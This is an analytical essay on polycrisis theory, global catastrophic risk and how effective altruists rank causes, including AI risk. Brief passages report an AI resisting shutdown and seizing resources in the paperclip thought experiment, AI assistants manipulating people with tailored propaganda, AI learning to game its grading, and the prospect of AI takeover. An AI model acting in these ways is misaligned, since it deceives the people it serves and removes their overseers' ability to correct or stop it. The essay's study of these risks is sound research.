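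These cases show that some risks are easier to manage than others, but they do not prove that AI or engineered pandemics will be as manageable. Metacrisis theorists have done little to measure this variation. They could take a large sample of dangers that governments restricted and record how often something equally harmful replaced them. Without such evidence, the theory rests mostly on well-chosen examples. The institute's pessimism would also weaken the case for its own programme. If past reforms usually backfired, an attempt to change the whole world's incentives might too, and Schmachtenberger himself calls social change on that scale unprecedented.

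### How a shock becomes a global catastrophe

Metacrisis theorists tend to move quickly from shared causes to the end of civilization, while researchers on catastrophic risk have looked more closely at the steps between. Many of these researchers used to study dangers such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war one by one. People who studied how the world is connected, including writers on polycrisis, usually considered smaller disasters. A newer framework joins the two fields.

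A catastrophe starts with a hazard, an event or process that could directly cause harm. A system's vulnerability determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard will cause. Amplification is the process by which a hazard does much more damage than its direct impact. In March 2021 the container ship Ever Given ran aground in the Suez Canal. The grounded ship was the hazard, and the dependence of so much trade on one canal was the vulnerability. Through amplification, one stuck ship caused billions of dollars of lost trade. On a far larger scale, smoke from a nuclear war could cool the planet and ruin harvests, starving people in countries that no missile had hit.

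The framework also includes latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change. If governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, a war or economic collapse that stopped the spraying would cause very rapid warming. The spraying would therefore reduce the risk from climate change but make a war or collapse more catastrophic.

Almost all catastrophic risk depends on what these researchers call the global system, the worldwide network of economic, social, political and cultural relations, together with the people and materials in it. Most people rely on this system for food, medicine and power, so its response to a hazard largely determines how many of them die. Many of the worst hazards also come from within it, including nuclear weapons and advanced AI. Even after an asteroid strike, which comes from outside the system, survivors would depend on trade,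 governments and farms for food. The researchers therefore prefer to speak of one global catastrophic risk with many contributors rather than a list of separate risks.

Some researchers think vulnerability to the largest shocks has been growing. Air passenger numbers doubled between 2000 and 2019, which helps diseases spread. Food production relies on a few staple grains, companies and exporting countries. People also depend on technologies that no individual fully understands. Connecting systems is like tying together a hundred ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. If this comparison holds, a long run of small, well-contained shocks would be poor evidence of safety against a very large one.

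The framework partly supports the metacrisis theorists, because competition rewards companies and states for creating hazards and for preferring efficiency to resilience. It also partly supports their opponents, because the main actors are so few that rules aimed at each group could achieve a good deal. Seventy-eight fossil fuel producers account for more than 70% of historical carbon dioxide emissions, nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead in AI. The researchers recommend looking for such points of leverage, such as access to computing power for AI.

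Assessing the total risk is much harder. Nobody can list all the ways the global system might fail, let alone agree on how likely they are, and any institution created to manage the system becomes part of it and could make things worse. The researchers therefore recommend structured methods for combining expert judgements, central offices to track risks, and rules that governments can revise quickly. They accept that their framework is not a complete causal model. Analysts can use it to decide where to look for danger, but it gives no probabilities and does not identify which vulnerability matters most.

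Not every polycrisis threatens civilization. If a global catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity, the threshold is now more than 800 million people. High estimates put deaths from Covid-19 at around 30 million, less than 4% of that threshold, and the war in Ukraine and the food and energy shocks that followed did not bring the total anywhere near it. A polycrisis that causes terrible suffering without becoming a global catastrophe may still leave the world less able to withstand the next shock. A second way of thinking about AI starts from that possibility.

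### Two routes to an AI catastrophe

Most writing on existential risk from AI is about a single overwhelming event. In a well-known thought experiment, engineers tell a superintelligent system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system resists being switched off and takes over the world's resources, because both help it make more paperclips, and humanity dies as a side effect. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of risk decisive and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

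Only the accumulative type of AI risk resembles a polycrisis. A superintelligent system could destroy a peaceful and prosperous world, but the accumulative type requires harms in several systems to interact. In the Cascade Institute's terms, the smaller harms are stresses and the final shock is a trigger event.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. In it, AI assistants manipulate people with propaganda tailored to each person, and fabricated evidence becomes so common that rational public debate is almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments extend surveillance, and people stop saying what they think and lose trust in institutions. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the world economy has split into rival blocs,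 and automated trading makes markets less stable. Constant monitoring and discriminatory profiling erode people's rights, which makes open criticism even harder.

In one hypothetical scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and the crash leads to riots. Governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust official information. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Each country is too busy with its own emergency to help the others, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization collapses.

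The evidence is much better for the separate harms than for the links between them. Kasirzadeh cites documented cases of European governments using spyware against opponents, and 2022 research in which a pharmaceutical company tested whether its drug-discovery software could design toxic compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. The job losses and the split in the world economy are assumptions of the story. The evidence all dates from 2024 or earlier, and none of it shows one AI harm setting off the next.

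The outages of November 2026 offer more recent evidence on one link, from insecurity to the failure of important systems, although as far as is known the failures came from hurried patches for flaws that AI had helped to find, not from an attack. The outages led to no market crash or unrest, so they do not support the later links. But they were far smaller than a blackout across three continents, so they cannot rule out a cascade on that scale either.

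For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the international control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. The two systems could operate together. One objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is a reason for better monitoring and computer simulations. That is fair, but regulators will not know which thresholds to watch until someone builds those simulations.

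A more serious objection is that the collapse of a civilization is not an existential catastrophe. Many past societies collapsed, and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more tightly connected, so a collapse could spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. Some researchers suggest that survivors could not industrialize again because earlier generations had burned the easily accessible fossil fuels, or that scattered groups might become too small to survive. Both ideas are speculative, and the scenario ends before either could happen. The scenario also assumes that damage builds up faster than people can repair it, even though they have about fifteen years to respond. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker reading, in which accumulating harms lead to a catastrophe that humanity could survive, and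 the case for this is considerably stronger.

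## Should causes be ranked one at a time? Effective altruism and AI risk

Harms that slowly weaken society make it harder to decide how to spend limited money. A foundation could work on preventing one catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, or on reducing a condition that makes many catastrophes more likely, such as hostility between great powers. Effective altruists usually decide by ranking problems. Some writers on polycrisis think this method fails when the problems are entangled.

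### How effective altruists rank problems

Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 at the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to the EA Forum's entry *ITN framework*. The initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, turned it into a formula in 2014, and people choosing a career can apply it with the help of 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. In *Against neglectedness* (2017), a critic of the method writes the factors as fractions. Multiplied together, they give the good that an extra dollar does:

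- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Suppose solving a health problem completely would save 100,000 lives, so that each 1% solved saves 1,000. The world spends $10 million a year on it, and a 10% increase in spending would solve 1% of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase, so it saves 1,000 lives. If the world already spent $1 billion a year, the same $1 million would increase spending by only 0.1% and save 10 lives.

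The formula allows for interactions between problems. 80,000 Hours says a score for importance should "ideally" include the benefits that progress on one problem brings to others. But these benefits are easy to leave out, and the way an analyst divides up the problems can hide them. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of that field. By the same logic, "international cooperation" might score badly even if one particular treaty would be excellent value.

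Effective altruist organizations mostly sort problems into three areas: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks, which include AI. A 2025 tally of ten organizations found the equivalent of about 198 full-time researchers comparing options within an area, 20 comparing whole areas, and 4 comparing particular projects across areas. The career advisers behind the guide were among the few who compared areas, but that year they decided to concentrate on AI. AI is itself splitting into several causes. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested that effective altruists also work on AI-driven persuasion, AI-assisted coups, and the welfare of AI systems.

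Most people in the movement therefore spend little time ranking causes and accept an earlier ranking. This makes it less likely that anyone is adding up the effects of one cause on another.

### The argument from entangled risks

The most direct attack on this way of working appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, in 2022. The author of the essay, *Effective Altruism Risks Perpetuating a (Severely) Harmful Worldview*, complains of a taste for "discrete, vertical interventions" and little interest in complexity. As it bears on ranking, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

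1. Global risks affect one another.
2. These effects are large.
3. People who assess risks separately miss them.
4. So people must address the risks together.

Risks affect one another. Egypt used to buy about 85% of its imported wheat from Russia and Ukraine, and its wheat prices rose by 44% when the war between the two countries began. AI can also raise other risks, even without being more capable than people. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that a race between states to develop AI could discourage safety precautions, make cooperation harder and increase the chance of armed conflict.

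Sceptics reply that long chains of causes are unlikely to run to the end. Suppose a drought causes migration, migration brings a nationalist government to power, and that government starts an arms race. If each of the three steps has a 50% chance, the whole chain has a 12.5% chance. Defenders of the argument answer that the world is a network, with many routes to the same result. With five independent chains like this, the chance that at least one runs to the end would be 49%. Real chains often share a link, such as nationalism, so the true figure would probably be lower.

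The individual links in a cascade also need checking. One effective altruist who urged the movement to study cascades wrote that climate change could create about 216 million refugees by 2050. A reader pointed out that the World Bank's figure is for people who move within their own countries, and the writer accepted the correction. The mistake matters because migration within a country is less likely to cause conflict between countries.

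The second premise, that the effects are large, is the weakest part of the case. *Effective Altruism Risks Perpetuating a (Severely) Harmful Worldview* does not estimate their size. It argues that even a small chance of several systems collapsing at once deserves attention because the result would be so bad. That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that work on interactions should come before work on AI or pandemics, which people defend with the same reasoning. One commenter thought the worst moments in recent history were dominated by a single problem, such as world war in 1939 or the pandemic in March 2020. The author replied that the pandemic belonged to a polycrisis because of its economic effects. Both descriptions fit, but neither shows how much of the harm came from interactions between crises.

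The third premise describes current practice fairly well, although the formula does not require anyone to ignore interactions. The essay, which also appears under the shorter title *Effective Altruism Risks Perpetuating a Harmful Worldview*, uses the example of climate change, which effective altruists have given relatively little attention. A climate activist disagreed in the comments, pointing out that climate action already receives hundreds of billions of dollars and so is not neglected in the way that other problems are. This is a good reason not to add a little more money to a very large budget, but a weaker reason to ignore climate change's effects on food supplies and politics, since by one estimate only about 5% of climate finance goes to helping people adapt.

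Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs another step. The author argues that separate responses may be "at best ineffective and at worst actively harmful", but exempts technical work on controlling AI, one of the movement's main priorities, because it is hard to see how that work could undermine wider efforts to make AI safe. This exemption may be too generous, because companies might release powerful systems sooner if better control made them more useful.

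The author also proposes adding research into worldviews to the list of causes, calling it an "overlooked cause area". The author recommends it because it is important and neglected, which are reasons effective altruists also give for recommending causes.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows when interactions change a ranking. Suppose there is a 40% chance that international cooperation breaks down. If cooperation holds, an AI disaster has a 5% chance and a pandemic disaster 1%. If it breaks down, these chances rise to 20% and 4%. Assume that in either case the two disasters are independent.

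If cooperation holds, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 95% × 99%, or 94.05%. If it breaks down, the chance is 80% × 96%, or 76.8%. Weighting these by 60% and 40% gives an overall chance of 87.15%. A donor can afford one of several equally priced programmes.

| What the programme does | Gain in the chance of avoiding both disasters (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Halves pandemic risk | 0.9 |
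| Halves the chance of a breakdown | 3.5 |
| Halves AI risk whether or not cooperation holds | 5.3 |
| Halves AI risk only if cooperation holds | 1.5 |

An analyst who listed only the two disasters would see an 11% risk from AI and a 2.2% risk from pandemics. The list would omit cooperation, although protecting it does almost four times as much good as halving pandemic risk. The critics are right to that extent. But if AI work succeeds whether or not cooperation holds, AI work still ranks first, even though the risks are strongly connected.

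The order reverses if AI work succeeds only when cooperation holds. This could happen if researchers found a safe but slow way to train AI, and competing companies refused to use it. The AI programme would then add 1.5 points, less than half as much as protecting cooperation. Protecting cooperation is the better choice unless the AI programme removes more than about a quarter of the AI risk that exists during a breakdown.

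Doing both also becomes more valuable. Protecting cooperation and funding the AI programme that depends on it adds 5.4 points, more than the total of 4.9 from doing each alone, because each makes the other more useful. If the AI programme works with or without cooperation, doing both adds about 7.4 points, less than the total of 8.8 from doing each alone, because the two programmes partly do the same job. The risks are equally entangled in both versions, so entanglement alone doesn't show that people should work on them together. The case for doing so depends on whether work on one risk makes work on the other more effective.

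The size of the effects matters too. If a breakdown raised each risk by only a tenth instead of fourfold, halving its chance would add about 0.1 points, and the list of two disasters would leave out almost nothing.

### Risk factors

Effective altruists already have a way to include cooperation in their list of causes. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk factor as a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if the condition is not itself such a catastrophe. He borrowed the idea from public health, where researchers count deaths from heart disease and cancer but also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked.

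Ord's main example is war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and suggests that removing the threat of such a war might eliminate as much as a tenth of that risk, or about 1.7 percentage points. This is a large effect for something that most lists of catastrophes leave out. But he also puts the existential risk from AI that does not share human values at one in ten. By these estimates, eliminating AI risk would reduce total risk more than five times as much as eliminating the threat of great-power war.

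This is a strong reply to the claim that ranking has no room for interactions. A writer on polycrisis could still object that the method measures what happens when one factor disappears and everything else stays the same. In the invented example, it would give the right value for cooperation alone but would not show that the AI programme depends on cooperation. Donors also cannot simply fund the end of great-power war. They need to know how much a particular treaty or negotiation would reduce the danger, which Ord's percentages do not measure.

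A related limit is that the standard formula suits only problems with diminishing returns, where each extra dollar achieves less than the last. For other problems, MacAskill and two colleagues replace neglectedness with "leverage", which *ITN framework* describes as how existing work on a problem changes the value of more work on it. If leverage also covered existing work on other problems, it would capture much of what the critics want, but someone would have to estimate it for every important pair of causes, and very few people do such work.

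### Specialists and the demand to address everything

Specialists have good reasons to stay within one cause. They can compare two campaigns for chickens without deciding how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's, because the answer affects both campaigns equally. Comparing a chicken campaign with a malaria programme requires an estimate of this, and estimates may differ a hundredfold. Specialists also learn details that generalists miss, such as which vaccine schedule works best.

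However, uncertainty about cooperation does not cancel out in the same way. In the invented example, a programme that halves AI risk only when cooperation holds adds 1.5 points, and one that halves it only during a breakdown adds 3.8. Someone choosing between two AI projects therefore needs a view on international politics, even if they never compare AI with another cause. As a fairly modest remedy, specialists can stay in their field but ask which outside conditions their projects depend on, and consult people who study those conditions.

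A different complaint is that "address everything together" gives people no way to decide what to do first. This came up on the EA Forum in 2023, when a reader asked why effective altruists paid so little attention to the metacrisis. One participant agreed that coordination failures were underrated but saw a vicious circle, because fixing broken institutions requires working ones. Another wanted a clear problem paired with a testable solution, such as approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. A defender of the metacrisis view answered that saving lives achieves little if the systems that keep people alive are failing, and named trust as a neglected bottleneck in almost every cause.

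Trust is at least a priority, but a donor still cannot tell what a million dollars would do for it. Other effective altruists who worry about cascades have made more practical proposals. They want to secure supplies of food, water, energy and shelter, because emergency food and quickly built housing are useful after a drought, a war or a pandemic. They answer the complaint by picking a few measures that help in many crises instead of demanding that everything be addressed. Those measures can compete with malaria nets or AI research for money.

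People can also address risks together by dividing the work. 80,000 Hours recommends a "portfolio approach", in which a large group spreads out over several problems and each member focuses on one or two. That would satisfy a moderate critic, provided someone checks how the group's efforts affect one another. A strict reading of the polycrisis argument requires every programme to tackle several crises at once, so donors would have to reject the AI programme in the example even when it does the most good.

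### Should AI come first?

The strongest case for ranking AI separately is that its dangers may be too serious and too close to leave until after wider reform. The research organization METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in three years. Public models could already do some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

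These figures measure ability, not danger, and the trend may not continue. But some experts expect danger soon. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Changing the incentives of the whole world economy would surely take longer than repairing the ozone layer, which is still recovering almost forty years after governments agreed to protect it with a treaty that covered one group of chemicals.

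Timing also affects the ranking. Suppose half of the AI risk in the invented example came too early for the programme protecting cooperation to affect. The programme's gain would then fall from 3.5 points to about 2. In the 2023 debate, one participant said that coordination would probably be their top priority if they expected advanced AI to arrive later. Another chose to work on AI because they thought it would probably cause a disaster before the other risks did, and would reconsider if that changed.

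Proponents of the polycrisis view can answer that rivalry and weak cooperation are part of AI risk. The race between states is one example, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that a company competing with a state might also cut corners on safety. Someone who puts AI first therefore has a reason to care about cooperation now. Short timelines make this more urgent, since there would be little time to repair relations after a dangerous system appeared.

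This answer is right about the cause but does not justify delaying technical work. Christiano worries that training rewards AI for scoring well instead of for helping people, and that AI is learning to game the grading. A treaty could give researchers more time to find a solution and make companies more willing to use it, but researchers would still have to find one.

Only a few companies and governments lead in AI, so they could agree on testing or the pace of development without first resolving every conflict between states, and long before any general reform of capitalism or world politics. Effective altruists already fund work on such agreements under the heading of AI governance. If advanced AI is only a few years away, the best response to entangled risks is probably to do technical and political work on AI side by side, and to spend on wider problems such as climate change or trade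 disputes mainly where they threaten a particular agreement. If it is decades away, broader work on cooperation has time to produce results, and the case for ranking it above some direct work on AI becomes much stronger.
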